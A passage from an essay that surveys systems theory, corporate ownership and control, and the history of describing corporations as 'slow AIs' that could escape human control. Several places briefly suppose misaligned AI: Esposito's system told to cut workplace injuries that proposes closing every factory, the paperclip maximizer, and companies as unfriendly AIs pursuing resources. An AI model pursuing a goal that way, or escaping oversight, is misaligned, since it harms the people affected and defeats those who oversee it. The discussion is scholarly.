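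*Autopoiesis and Critical Social Systems Theory* (2010) quotes Maturana and Varela's definition of autopoiesis. A system's components must keep regenerating the network of processes that produced them, and they must make the system a distinct unit in the space where they exist. A cell can replace most of its molecules and remain the same cell because the pattern of production continues. Maturana and Varela thought biologists could explain this without attributing a purpose to the cell, and a section of *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, the 1980 English edition of their work, is titled "Purposelessness".

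### From cells to communications

In *Social Systems* (1984), Luhmann treated life as only one kind of autopoiesis, alongside minds, which produce thoughts from thoughts, and social systems, which produce communications from communications. In *Niklas Luhmann and Cybernetics*, Paetau counts Wiener and Ashby among the thinkers who deeply influenced Luhmann, although Luhmann never called his theory cybernetic.

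For Luhmann, a communication combines information, an utterance and an understanding. Suppose a nurse tells a colleague that the ward is full. She has picked this fact out of many (information) and chosen to say it aloud (utterance), and her colleague takes it as a request to stop admitting patients (understanding). Even if he has misunderstood her, his reply continues the exchange. Her private thoughts are not part of the exchange unless somebody puts them into words.

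People therefore belong to the environment of a social system. The nurse's fear can affect the hospital if she speaks up, resigns or makes a mistake that someone reports, but the fear itself stays in her mind. Luhmann used the term "structural coupling" for this lasting dependence between separate systems.

### One appointment from start to finish

Luhmann's *Organization and Decision* describes organizations as systems that reproduce themselves through decisions. The sociologist Michael Grothe-Hammer explains that a decision communicates the rejected alternatives along with the chosen one, which provokes opposition. Organizations cope with this opposition by relying on further decisions.

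Suppose a hospital needs an accountant. In January the board approves the post and the salary. The personnel office advertises for someone with a professional qualification, without asking again whether the hospital can afford the post. Forty people apply. A clerk rejects the 28 who lack the qualification, and a panel interviews four of the others. The panel hesitates between Ms Diaz and Mr Novak, then chooses Diaz by two votes to one. The minutes record that the panel applied the published criteria and chose Diaz.

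The payroll office receives only a name and a starting date, so it doesn't weigh the candidates again. Luhmann called this uncertainty absorption, a term he took from James March and Herbert Simon. When Novak complains, the hospital points to the criteria, the panel's membership and the board's approval, all of which are earlier decisions.

By signing her contract, Diaz agrees to accept the hospital's decisions as a basis for her own work. In May she refuses to pay an invoice that has no purchase order. The purchasing department treats her refusal as a decision because the hospital gave her post that authority. The following January, the board reads her report on such invoices and tightens the rules on ordering, which changes what her successors can approve.

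Luhmann called decisions that guide many later ones "decision premises". They include rules and targets, lines of authority, and appointments. Appointments count because they shape what colleagues expect. If Diaz is appointed, for example, colleagues who know her will expect careful answers.

One panel member may have voted for Diaz because she reminded him of his sister. If he never said so, his vote is part of the hospital but his reason isn't. Andersen's *The undecidability of decision* follows Luhmann in treating decisions as communications, without tracing them back to anyone's intentions.

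An organization that is "independent of its members" in Luhmann's sense still needs them to operate. If all the staff left for good, the hospital would stop, just as a conversation stops when the speakers fall asleep. But Luhmann didn't consider members part of the organization, in the same way that nobody would call a speaker's brain cells part of the conversation. The hospital can replace every employee over forty years and continue, as long as new decisions still connect to old ones. Evidence is needed to determine how much a particular chief executive changes the hospital's decisions, because the definition leaves that open. List, by contrast, holds that people make up a group agent.

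### The corporation as a chain of messages

The German legal scholar Gunther Teubner used Luhmann's theory to explain what a corporation is. In *How the Law Thinks* (1989), he argues that organizations "think" in the sense that their internal communications build a picture of the world that differs from their members' own. For example, a bank's reports might describe its loans as safe while most of its loan officers privately doubt it.

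In Teubner's account, an organization becomes an actor only when its communications describe it as a unit and attribute actions to that unit. If a brewery announces that it has bought a rival, the purchase becomes part of the brewery's identity, which helps settle which later acts count as its own. Teubner calls this a "cyclical linkage of identity and action". He sees the legal person as a flow of messages to which the law gives rights and duties, not as a fiction or, as in Gierke's real-entity theory, a group with a will of its own.

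### Rats, dogs and electronic agents

In *Rights of Non-humans?*, the lecture version of a 2006 article, Teubner (2007) asks why the law should give rights only to people and organizations. He begins with a church court in Autun, France, which tried rats in 1522 for eating the barley crop. Their lawyer raised so many procedural points that the court adjourned indefinitely, and the rats won by default.

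Teubner thinks people treat non-humans as persons mainly to cope with uncertainty. Someone who can't tell what is happening inside a machine can still ask it a question, watch how it reacts and choose the next step accordingly. A chess player can plan against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in this way without deciding whether it makes choices.

Luhmann restricted action to people and social systems, and thought AI manipulated symbols without forming meaning. Teubner sees no compelling reason for this restriction and points out that contract law already goes beyond it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model law, lets electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions.

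Teubner doesn't claim that software or dogs can do everything a corporation can, since they don't communicate about themselves as a corporation does. He therefore borrows two ideas from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. An "actant" needs only to resist prediction and respond to what people do, and a "hybrid" is an association of people and actants in which the people supply the skills the actants lack. Corporations, animals and electronic agents are then all candidates for legal action because a surrounding social system attributes actions to them, whether or not they have minds. This makes it easier to design a legal status for software, but it doesn't help in judging how capable or dangerous the software is, since even a device as simple as a tram ticket machine raises the question of who made the contract.

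Teubner expected the new actors to have different standing in different parts of society. Labour unions were powerful in politics at the start of the twentieth century but still lacked legal personality, and software agents might likewise succeed in markets but not in politics or religion. Legal rights protect animals from people, he argued, whereas with electronic agents "It is society that needs to defend itself against the new actors". Teubner's *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018) rejects full legal personality for software and proposes limited kinds of status for single agents, for teams of people and computers, and for systems of many agents.

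### Communication without intelligence

The Italian sociologist Elena Esposito, who studied under Luhmann, uses his theory to dispute the term "artificial intelligence." In *Artificial Communication?* (2017), she argues that algorithms became more efficient once they no longer had to reproduce human thinking, only the ability to communicate.

In Luhmann's theory of communication, readers use a text to produce their own thoughts and never receive the writer's. Esposito (2025), in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that an algorithm can be a partner in communication if its output helps people produce information that matters to them. The usual view, that communication moves a thought from one head to another, would rule this out because a program has no thoughts. Esposito's example is machine translation, which began to work well when programmers stopped teaching computers grammar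 and had them look for regularities in huge collections of multilingual text. She argues that the intelligence comes from people, who supply the training data, tune the system and give it feedback.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) uses the same step to get around a problem in the philosophy of Ludwig Wittgenstein, who tied the meaning of words to their use in shared human activities. A language model doesn't obviously share those activities, but Luhmann's separation of communication from consciousness allows it to take part anyway. *Mind the Gap!* (2023) applies Luhmann's theory to making AI decisions understandable. If information can't pass directly from one system to another, as Luhmann held, a model can't pass its reasons directly to a user, who has to build an understanding from what the model displays.

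Esposito mentions Bostrom's superintelligence and the 2023 open letter on the dangers of AI, and calls the fear of an alien mind that replaces human intelligence groundless. But she also thinks AI creates very difficult alignment problems. In her example, a system asked to cut workplace injuries drastically might propose closing every factory permanently. The paperclip maximizer could also do harm without humanlike understanding or will. Her argument therefore answers only the fears that depend on a humanlike mind. It also applies better to chatbots than to AI agents, which can carry out plans as well as discuss them.

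### Objections from biology, philosophy and research practice

Maturana and Varela both doubted that a theory of cells could be a theory of society. Stafford Beer disagreed, arguing in his preface to their work that social institutions were autopoietic and therefore alive. Varela replied in 1979 that institutions don't produce their components the way a cell does, and that a broader idea of autonomy described them better. Maturana later complained that Luhmann had left out the people, without whom there would be no communication.

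Luhmann answered that he had separated autopoiesis from life, and that a person can't produce a communication alone either, because someone else has to understand it. The second point shows that one mind isn't enough, but not that communications produce other communications. An enzyme builds a protein, whereas an email can only prompt someone to write another email. Autopoiesis probably works better as an analogy for organizations than as a literal description of them.

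The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who believed that people can reach agreement by exchanging reasons, objected that Luhmann had made persons disappear. *Luhmann Reconsidered* (2009) reports his complaint that the theory leaves isolated minds, like Robinson Crusoes, living in administrations with mailboxes for incoming and outgoing messages. This makes it hard to see who could agree on anything, or who should be held responsible for a hospital's mistakes.

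In *Social Systems*, Luhmann replied that people have more freedom in the environment of society than they would as parts of it, including the freedom to behave irrationally or immorally. Teubner adds that Habermas never made clear whether mutual understanding happens in people's minds or in their communication. Neither reply settles who is responsible. If the hospital's panel had rejected Novak because of his nationality, a court might blame the panel members, the hospital or both. Luhmann could describe any of these rulings as a communication that attributes an act to somebody, but his theory gives no reason to prefer one.

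Other critics say that the theory can't be tested. Besio and Pronzini (2010), in *Inside Organizations and Out*, admit that researchers who use it have lacked sound guidance on method, and propose principles for designing studies. Defenders can reply that Luhmann's basic concepts are meant to guide researchers' attention, not to make predictions. That is reasonable, but it means that no observation could show that an organization consists of people. Researchers could still test narrower claims. For example, if decision premises matter more than personalities, replacing the hospital's finance staff should change its payments less than rewriting its payment rules would.

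Many readers also find the theory incomprehensible. Teubner opens his 1989 article by describing an American law professor who responded to one of Luhmann's papers by quoting "Jabberwocky", Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. Teubner replies that ordinary language can't express the new idea because it assumes that individuals act. He then states the idea in four short points, mostly in ordinary language, which somewhat weakens his defense.

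### Contact with writing on AI risk

This tradition has probably had little influence on English-language writing about AI risk. Much of it appeared first in German, and *Organization and Decision*, published in 2000, had no English translation until 2018. The tradition is also of little use for comparing a company with a paperclip maximizer, because Luhmann's organization need not pursue a single goal. It continues as long as each decision leads to another, and it could escape everyone's control without having any goal.

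The contact that exists comes mostly from Luhmann's side. Esposito cites Bostrom, whereas Stross's speech on slow AIs doesn't mention Luhmann. Teubner asked whether people could bring transactions run by electronic agents back under human control, but his notes cite legal scholars, sociologists and philosophers, and none of the well-known writers on AI risk. Both he and List cite Solum's 1992 article, so they share a source even if neither influenced the other.

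## The company independent of its owners

Luhmann defined an organization as separate from its people. Economists and lawyers asked the more practical question of whether a company's owners can still decide what it does. If nobody can, a large company starts to look like a machine that runs by itself.

### Other people's money

In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described the joint-stock companies of his day. A court of directors ran the business, while most shareholders made no attempt to understand it and accepted whatever dividend they got. Shareholders could lose only what they had put in, so many people who would never have risked joining a partnership bought shares. Smith expected the directors to be careless and wasteful because they were "the managers rather of other people's money than of their own".

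Smith thought this neglect was why such companies had seldom succeeded in foreign trade without a monopoly, and often failed even with one. The Royal African Company went bankrupt. The Hudson's Bay Company did better, partly because it had few shareholders and a modest capital, so it could be nearly as vigilant as a partnership. He worried about neglect but did not suggest that a company might have purposes of its own.

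The legal scholar Susan Watson (2021), in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, sees the same separation as the reason companies succeeded. Members of the English East India Company at first invested in temporary funds that ended after one or a few voyages. A charter of 1657 made the fund permanent. Watson argues that the directors then served the fund, and the shareholders at any given time could no longer overrule them. This let the company plan for the long term and grow. She concludes that corporations are "already almost automated entities", and that putting AI in the boardroom may be only a small final step.

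Her history probably overstates how independent the directors were. Smith wrote that a general court of shareholders often had some control over directors, and Watson's *Artificial Persons in the AI Age* accepts that shareholders together keep ultimate control, because they can liquidate the company. The British government began supervising the East India Company in 1784 and took over its Indian territories in 1858.

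The word "automated" depends on a broad definition of AI as the ability of a non-natural entity to make choices by evaluating options. A company board meets this definition, but people do the evaluating. Watson's better argument is that directors do not bring their whole selves to the job. Their legal duties and the pressure to increase the company's value limit how far they can act on their own consciences.

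### Who controlled the 200 largest companies

The American lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means made the separation of ownership and control famous with *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Its main figures came from an earlier article by Means (1931), *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, which listed the 200 largest American nonfinancial companies at the end of 1929. These 42 railroads, 52 public utilities and 106 industrial firms held nearly half the assets of all American nonfinancial companies.

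Means defined control as the actual power to choose all or most of the board of directors. He called a company private if a small group owned about 80 percent or more, and majority-owned if the group held between half and 80 percent. Other owners kept control through a legal device, such as non-voting shares or a pyramid of holding companies. Someone who owns just over half of company A, which owns just over half of company B, controls B with about a quarter of its capital. Each further layer halves that fraction. The Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid to control eight railroads with more than $2 billion in assets, on an investment of less than $20 million.

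Under minority control, one shareholder had a large enough block, usually at least 20 percent, to attract the extra votes needed to win elections. Under management control, no shareholder had a block that large. The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, owned 0.34 percent, and the top twenty together owned 2.7 percent. Most shareholders in such a company either didn't vote or signed their votes over to a committee that the managers had picked. The managers could therefore choose their own successors. Means compared this to a pope appointing the cardinals who will elect the next pope.

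| Ultimate control, end of 1929 | Share of companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 44% | 58% |
| Legal device | 21% | 22% |
| Minority holder | 23% | 14% |
| Majority owner | 5% | 2% |
| Private owner | 6% | 4% |
| Receiver (insolvent) | 1% | negligible |

Companies under management control made up a larger share by wealth than by number because they were larger than average. Means warned that many of the classifications were careful guesses. He had reasonably reliable information on nearly two-thirds of the companies, and for some of the rest he relied on what he called "street knowledge".

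*Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2009) points out that managers controlled fewer than half of the companies even by Berle and Means's own count. Only 21 companies met their clear test for management control, that no shareholder had 20 percent of the votes. In the other cases they counted as manager-controlled, Berle and Means either presumed that managers were in charge or traced control to a second company that its own managers controlled.

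The results of later studies depended heavily on how large a block of shares researchers counted as control. Robert Larner set the threshold for minority control at 10 percent and found that 85 percent of the 200 largest non-financial companies in 1963 had no controlling owner. Jean-Marie Chevalier set it at 5 percent and classified only 40 percent of the 200 largest manufacturers of 1965 as controlled by management. The samples differed too, but the threshold probably explains much of the gap. Cheffins and Bank regard 5 percent as the lowest realistic threshold, because a smaller block is unlikely to decide a vote. They conclude that the typical very large American company has no dominant shareholder, although there are many exceptions.

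Even where Berle and Means were right, managers still controlled the companies, and owners could sometimes take control back. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5 percent of Standard Oil of Indiana, asked its chairman to resign. The chairman refused, and Rockefeller removed him by winning the votes of 59 percent of all shares. Means doubted that a less rich and famous man could have done it with such a small stake.

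### Rule by managers, or by their staff

In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), the American philosopher James Burnham, a former Trotskyist, argued that capitalism was giving way to rule by the managers, engineers and officials who ran factories and government agencies, rather than to socialism. These managers would control the state, which would own industry. He thought Stalin's Russia had gone furthest, with Nazi Germany behind it and Roosevelt's New Deal at an early stage. He rejected Berle and Means's claim that ownership and control could separate. In his view, people who can't control a thing don't own it, so the managers were becoming the true owners.

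George Orwell replied in "Second Thoughts on James Burnham" (1946). He agreed that society was drifting towards oligarchy, but noted that Burnham had expected Germany to win the war and to attack Russia only after defeating Britain. Orwell thought Burnham kept predicting that whatever was happening would continue, partly because Burnham admired power. He complained that Burnham never asked why people want power. Orwell nevertheless used Burnham's idea of a world divided among three super-states in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

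Burnham's theory offers little support for the idea of an autonomous company, since his managers are a ruling class that runs organizations for its own benefit. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith came closer to that idea in *The New Industrial State* (1967), because he thought that power had moved below the top managers. The Ford Motor Company sold its first car within months of its founding in 1903, whereas the Mustang of 1964 took about three and a half years to prepare. A project like that needs engineers, market researchers, accountants and lawyers, each of whom knows things the others don't. A chief executive who overrules them usually knows less about the problem than they do.

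Galbraith used the word "technostructure" for everyone who brings specialized knowledge to a company's group decisions, and he called it the brain of the enterprise. He thought its first goal was survival, which required the company to earn enough to keep shareholders quiet and avoid depending on bankers. Beyond that point, it preferred growth in sales to higher profits, because growth brings jobs and promotions. It also used advertising and long-term contracts to make demand predictable, since a sudden change in taste could ruin years of planning.

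Of the economists discussed here, Galbraith comes closest to describing a slow AI. The company he describes has an intelligence that no single member possesses, and it pursues survival and resources no matter what it makes, much as instrumental convergence predicts. But he wrote decades before AI researchers named that thesis, and he attributed the behavior more simply to employees wanting to keep their jobs and advance. He also overestimated how well size protects a company. General Motors and US Steel, giants of his day, lost ground to foreign rivals over the next two decades, and in the 1980s corporate raiders bought many large companies and replaced their managers.

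### Takeovers and contracts

The legal scholar Henry Manne had already explained why managers might be less secure than they seemed. In "Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control" (1965), he argued that bad management lowers a company's share price, which makes the company a bargain for anyone who could run it better. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 million, and better managers could raise that to $150 million. A buyer who pays $120 million gives the old shareholders a gain of $20 million, replaces the managers, and makes $30 million if the new ones succeed. Managers who know this have a reason to run the company well even if no buyer appears.

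On this argument, scattered ownership makes managers easier to remove, because no family with a large block can refuse to sell. Cheffins and Bank quote a *New York Times* article that made a similar observation about railroads in 1902. But the threat is limited, since managers in the example could waste several million dollars a year before a bid became worth its cost. From the 1980s, American boards also adopted "poison pills", which let other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if a hostile buyer acquires too many.

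*Theory of the Firm* (1976), by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, is the best-known reply to the idea of an autonomous company. It opens with Smith's passage on directors. Jensen and Meckling wanted to explain why people keep investing in companies if managers are as careless as Smith said. They answered with the concept of agency costs, which are the losses that arise when one person acts on behalf of another, plus the cost of preventing those losses.

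Suppose a founder owns all of a company worth $1 million. She wants a luxury office that would lower the company's value by $10,000 but is worth only $6,000 to her. As sole owner she pays the full $10,000, so she doesn't buy it. If she sells half the company but keeps running it, the office costs her only $5,000, because the new shareholders bear the rest. She now buys it, and $4,000 of value is lost.

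Investors can foresee this, so they value the company at $990,000 and pay $495,000 for their half instead of $500,000. The founder ends up with $495,000 in cash, shares worth $495,000 and an office worth $6,000 to her, or $996,000 in all. She has borne the whole $4,000 loss. She would be $3,000 better off if she could hire an auditor for $1,000 to stop her from buying the office. People therefore set up audits, bonuses and reporting rules voluntarily, and companies can thrive even though managers' interests differ from those of shareholders. The argument is weaker if investors can't foresee the waste, or if managers find new ways to benefit themselves after the shares have been sold.

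Jensen and Meckling concluded that a firm is a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals. Workers, lenders, suppliers and shareholders each make their own bargain, and the firm's behavior is the outcome of these bargains. On this view, it is a mistake to ask what a company wants. They remarked that people seldom treat the wheat market as a person with intentions but often make that error about organizations. If they are right, Galbraith's company has no goal of survival, only employees who would like to keep their jobs. *On the Origins, Meaning and Influence of Jensen and Meckling's Definition* describes the definition as a response to American politics in the early 1970s and recounts that the two economists later used it in public debates about corporate regulation.

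Contracts need parties, however, and when a bank lends to a carmaker, the borrower is the company itself. Separate contracts among individuals could hardly replace that legal person, although it doesn't need a mind. The comparison with markets raises a bigger problem, because a market can crash even when no trader wants it to, and a nexus of contracts could also do harm that none of its parties chose. Jensen and Meckling's argument counts against the idea that a company wants something, but it doesn't rule out a company that nobody controls.

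### Families, index funds and founders

Berle and Means studied only American companies. In "Corporate Ownership Around the World" (1999), Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer traced the ultimate owners of the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 wealthy economies. They counted an owner with 20 percent of the votes as controlling, and found that 36 percent of the companies had no controlling owner, while families controlled 30 percent and states 18 percent. All 20 British companies lacked a controlling owner, as did 18 of the Japanese and 16 of the American ones, but every Mexican company had one. A theory of companies without controlling owners therefore describes listed companies well in only a few countries.

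In the United States, share ownership has since become concentrated in index funds, which hold every company in a stock market index. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that the three largest managers of such funds, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at companies in the S&P 500 index. These managers could decide many contested board elections, so shareholders have more power than they did at the Pennsylvania Railroad. But fund managers, like the company directors Smith described, look after other people's money, and they earn only a small fee on any gain, so they have little reason to study each company closely.

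A similar worry about banks proved largely unfounded. In 1968 a congressional study of 650 large American companies found that in nearly a third of them, one of 49 major banks held at least 5 percent of the common stock, mostly on behalf of clients. Some writers concluded that bankers ruled industry, but Cheffins and Bank argue that the banks rarely interfered and usually sold their shares when a company did badly. An index fund can't do that while the company stays in the index, so its managers have more reason to use their votes than the banks had.

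Some founders of technology companies have kept control through unequal voting rights, an arrangement Means would have recognised. In 1925 the carmaker Dodge Brothers issued common stock, four-fifths of it without votes, so an investment bank controlled the $130 million company with shares worth less than $2.25 million. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13 percent of Meta but held about 61 percent of the votes, because his shares carried ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Elon Musk had no such shares at Tesla and said he was worried about being removed after building a "robot army" there. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved an award that could raise his stake to about a quarter of the company.

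Meta and Alphabet are therefore poor examples of companies without a controlling owner, although both are leading developers of AI. No takeover can remove Zuckerberg without his consent, so the discipline Manne described does not apply to him either. Galbraith's point about specialized knowledge still applies, because a founder with a majority of the votes can dismiss the board but still doesn't know what thousands of engineers know. Studies of chief executives address how much one person at the top can change a company's conduct.

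## How corporations came to be called slow AIs

Galbraith thought a large company knew more than its chief executive because it had committees of specialists. Science-fiction writers were more willing to treat the company as a creature. The earliest known use of "slow AI" for a corporation is in Stross's December 2017 speech at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. Someone may have used the phrase earlier in a talk or a forgotten blog post, because people were already discussing most parts of the idea.

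### Organisms and alien invaders

In the novel *Neuromancer* (1984), William Gibson wrote of the multinational companies that ruled his future world: "Viewed as organisms, they had attained a kind of immortality." Killing a dozen executives would not destroy a company, because others were waiting to take their places. In his short story "New Rose Hotel", from the same year, a character imagines an alien who comes to Earth to identify the planet's dominant form of intelligence and picks the multinationals. That is very close to the later claim, but Gibson didn't call companies AIs. The AIs in *Neuromancer* are computer systems that a special police force tries to keep from growing too clever.

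In *Accelerando* (2005), a novel about a family living through the singularity, Stross made companies into software. An inventor in the book sets up a network of automated companies that pass assets among themselves faster than lawyers can follow. Later, a spaceship's crew meets an alien that is a kind of living financial fraud. The first part of the novel is titled "Slow Takeoff", but these companies are fast and run on computers. The 2017 speech is about ordinary companies with human staff, so the novel is more a sign of Stross's long interest in the subject than a precursor of the phrase "slow AIs".

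Stross came closer to the comparison in his blog post "Invaders from Mars". Frase (2010) responded the same day, 10 December 2010, in *Marx's Theory of Alien Nation*. According to Frase, Stross wanted to explain why so many people feel that voting changes nothing. His answer was that the law first recognised corporations as persons, and corporations then captured the democratic process through corruption and bribery. Stross called the corporation a "hive organism" that doesn't share human priorities. Its aims were to grow, to profit and to avoid pain, by which he meant lawsuits, prosecutions and a falling share price.

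Futurismic's *Aliens among us* (2010) quotes the post's conclusion that the world now serves "non-human entities with non-human goals" and that people are living "in the aftermath of an alien invasion". In this view, individuals either work for the invaders, often very comfortably, or get steamrollered. The economist Paul Krugman replied that greedy individuals were a better explanation than hive minds.

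In the passages that readers quoted, Stross calls the corporation an organism and an alien but does not mention AI. Futurismic also pointed out that he was not the first to describe companies as powerful non-human entities, and one reader claimed to have been muttering for years that they were an invasive species. AI is a better comparison than an alien in one respect, because people design companies and write the laws that govern them.

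### Corporations as unfriendly AI

That same winter, members of LessWrong, an online forum where many people concerned about AI risk met, were discussing a similar idea. They called an AI whose goals conflict with human welfare an "unfriendly AI", or UFAI. *The UFAI among us* asked readers to imagine an AI made of people, each doing part of a task, and to consider whether it would be less likely than a computer to develop its own goals. It then said that readers probably already belonged to such an AI, adding, "We call them corporations."

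He didn't think corporations were well designed. They pass information down a hierarchy much better than they pass it up, which reminded him of AI programs from the 1970s. He was more interested in their values. Corporations seek allies, status, resources and independence, much as people do, although they lack bodies and have different needs. He concluded that such values are a predictable response to competition at a certain level of intelligence, and that other AIs might therefore start out with similar values.

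One objection is that corporations resemble people because people run them. The author answered with the example of Joe, an Apple employee who wants more money for himself. If Apple simply carried out its employees' wishes, it would give its money to Joe and his colleagues. Apple instead tries to make money for itself, so the author argued that it must have acquired its own goal, with the same form as Joe's.

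Commenters on the post offered a simpler explanation, which was that Apple's founders set it up to make money and the shareholders who own it want it to do so. One commenter wrote that founders who wanted cheese would have built a corporation that wanted cheese. Another noted that some people see high executive pay as employees redirecting a company's money to themselves. These replies seriously weaken the argument about Apple, since the company can seek profit because its owners told it to, without developing values of its own.

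The commenters also argued about speed. One wrote that corporations, unlike computer programs, could not go through an intelligence explosion, and that rivals, governments and customers kept them in check. Another replied that a modern company sent back to the 1950s, with only the technology of the time, would quickly outdo its competitors through better methods alone. On this view, companies improve themselves, but each round takes about ten years. The commenters were therefore discussing the idea that corporations are slow AIs, though not under that name, roughly seven years before Stross's speech.

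A sceptical commenter complained that people used the comparison to divert effort from a neglected danger to an old political quarrel, and found it odd that they never said the same about governments and religions. Another participant calls the commenter Eliezer, and he was almost certainly Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder. In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky had argued that corporations don't evolve as living things do, because a new company doesn't copy an old one closely enough for small improvements to build up over generations.

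Others in the thread questioned how widely the label should apply. One thought it useless to call ancient Egypt an unfriendly AI (UFAI), even though it had used enormous resources to cover the desert in mausoleums. Another pointed out that the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of AI, was itself a nonprofit corporation. The post's author admitted that he had chosen "UFAI" more for its emotional impact than for accuracy.

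There is little sign that the post and Stross influenced each other. A commenter on *The UFAI among us* quoted "Invaders from Mars" and remarked that Stross seemed to share the author's line of thought, which suggests that readers noticed the resemblance afterwards. The author acknowledged that Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, had raised some of the same points in a talk two weeks before the post. People who worried about AI were therefore familiar with the comparison well before it became a popular way to dismiss them.

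### Fear of AI as fear of companies

In 2015 Edge, the website that published Hillis's talk, asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. One answer, *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, used corporations to calm fears about such machines. It called corporations sociopaths that had done great damage, but also argued that they had done much good by competing to sell things people want and mostly obeying the law. It predicted that boards of directors would hand more and more decisions to computers until computers ran the companies. Customers would then get better goods at lower prices, because the machines would have to earn money to pay for their electricity.

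He was much more worried about governments, which make their own laws and compete through taxation and war as well as persuasion. He wrote that things could go very badly if Hobbes's Leviathan acquired a superintelligent brain. His optimism about companies depends on machines continuing to obey laws that people made, but he expected the machines to have a reason to serve people only "for a while".

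In July of the same year, the novelist and journalist Cory Doctorow used corporations to explain why people fear AI in *Skynet Ascendant*, named after the computer system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. In his view, popular science fiction predicts the future poorly but reflects its readers' hopes and fears well. Stories of giant space projects suited the years after the Second World War, when governments built motorways and the middle class grew richer. The cyberpunk fiction of the 1980s, including *Neuromancer*, suited an age in which wealth was moving back to the richest. Doctorow wrote of the present experience behind the fear of AI, "I think it’s corporations."

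In his account, corporations are autonomous technologies that people have already built, with bodies spread across the world. They run on a kind of code made up of financial regulations and accounting rules. They are neither hostile nor sympathetic to humans, whom he calls their "gut-flora", necessary as a group but disposable as individuals. He compares a company attacking a troublesome person to a patient taking antibiotics.

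Doctorow went too far when he wrote that the code forbids companies to treat people with empathy, since American law gives boards the latitude that Kuipers described. He also argued that people feared AI more than its abilities warranted, citing poorly targeted online advertisements. That argument was reasonable in 2015, but AI systems have since become far more capable, so it no longer supports his explanation.

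The method is hard to check. One of Doctorow's readers thought zombies were a better guide to the mood of the time than AI, and suggested they expressed a fear of rebellious masses. Both interpretations are plausible, but neither comes with evidence about what audiences were thinking.

Several writers made related claims in the last months of 2017. In his book *WTF?*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly called financial markets the first rogue AI. He described them as a hybrid of people and software that society had given a single instruction, to increase returns to shareholders. They now followed it at the expense of workers and customers, though he thought people could still change the instruction. The writer Jeremy Lent claimed in the title of an essay that AI had already taken over and was "called the corporation". The MetaFilter discussion *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017)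 began on 18 December, shortly before the congress in Leipzig. It was about an essay in which Ted Chiang compared Silicon Valley's idea of superintelligence to unrestrained capitalism.

| Date | Source | Description of the company or market |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Gibson, *Neuromancer* | Immortal organism |
| 2005 | Stross, *Accelerando* | Companies that are software |
| December 2010 | Stross, "Invaders from Mars" | Hive organism and alien invader |
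| Winter 2010–11 | *The UFAI among us* | Unfriendly AI with human parts |
| January 2015 | Edge | Non-human autonomous entity, mostly useful |
| July 2015 | Doctorow | Autonomous technology with human "gut-flora" |
| October 2017 | O'Reilly, *WTF?* | Financial markets as a rogue AI |
| December 2017 | Stross | "Very old, very slow" AI |

### The speech of December 2017

Stross presented the comparison as a tool for forecasting. He said he used to write about the world ten years ahead by assuming that 90 percent of it already existed, 9 percent could be predicted from trends, and 1 percent would be a complete surprise. He had since revised the shares to 80, 15 and 5 percent, and wanted to explain the extra strangeness.

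Stross called transhumanism, the movement that hopes to transcend human limits through technology, "a warmed-over Christian heresy", which his audience might not have expected from the author of *Accelerando*. He said that the story of the singularity kept relying on miracles. He cited as evidence Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI tortures everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it, which he compared to hell. (The Edge contributor had discussed the same idea as an unlikely but terrifying possibility.) Stross thought programmers were building self-optimizing tools that resembled a human mind no more than a Boeing 737 resembles a seagull.

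He then said that people had developed artificial intelligence "no earlier than 1553 and no later than 1844". The later date is when Britain passed the Joint Stock Companies Act. He didn't explain the earlier one, but it probably refers to the English merchants who pooled their money in 1553 to send ships towards Russia, in a venture that became the Muscovy Company. These dates mark when companies gained a particular legal and financial form, rather than any change in how well they could think.

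Stross next compared a corporation's staff to bees in a hive, because they can be replaced. So can its chief executive, as happened that autumn when the film producer Harvey Weinstein was dismissed by his own company. Stross added that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500 share index had fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20. Such figures usually measure how long a company stays in the index. They exaggerate how often companies go out of business, because a company can also leave the index by being too small or by merging with another.

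Stross's most important argument in the speech was that companies with different goals all need revenue. He described Tesla as a battery maximizer and SpaceX as a maximizer of payloads in orbit, but argued that without revenue, any company goes bankrupt or a larger one buys it. He called this instrumental convergence and compared making money to breathing in mammals.

The comparison with breathing supports only part of his claim. Mammals must breathe, but they don't try to breathe as much as possible, and a company can likewise need revenue to survive without trying to maximize it. Uber, which Stross discussed later in the speech, had heavily subsidised its drivers to put competitors out of business. A company can evidently lose money for years if its investors expect to gain later. Stross's argument works better as a claim about which companies survive in the long run than as one about every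 company's goals.

Stross partly accepted this limit. He conceded that companies have several agendas at once and that the car industry alone was not a pure paperclip maximizer. But he thought it began to resemble one when combined with oil companies, road builders and insurers, and that together these industries had reshaped cities and killed about one and a quarter million people a year in road accidents. However, nobody directs this group of industries, and their interests often conflict. An insurer, for example, would usually prefer fewer crashes.

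He also used cars as evidence that people can restrain companies. In the 1930s, brakes on all four wheels were optional, and in the 1950s, seat belts weren't standard. He credited regulation with making cars safer and cleaner, but thought it could fail in two ways.

In regulatory capture, an industry gains control of the agency that should supervise it. Stross's example was Ajit Pai, a former lawyer for the telecommunications company Verizon who then headed the American agency that regulates it. Stross admitted that the problem is hard to avoid, because people who understand a complicated industry usually come from it.

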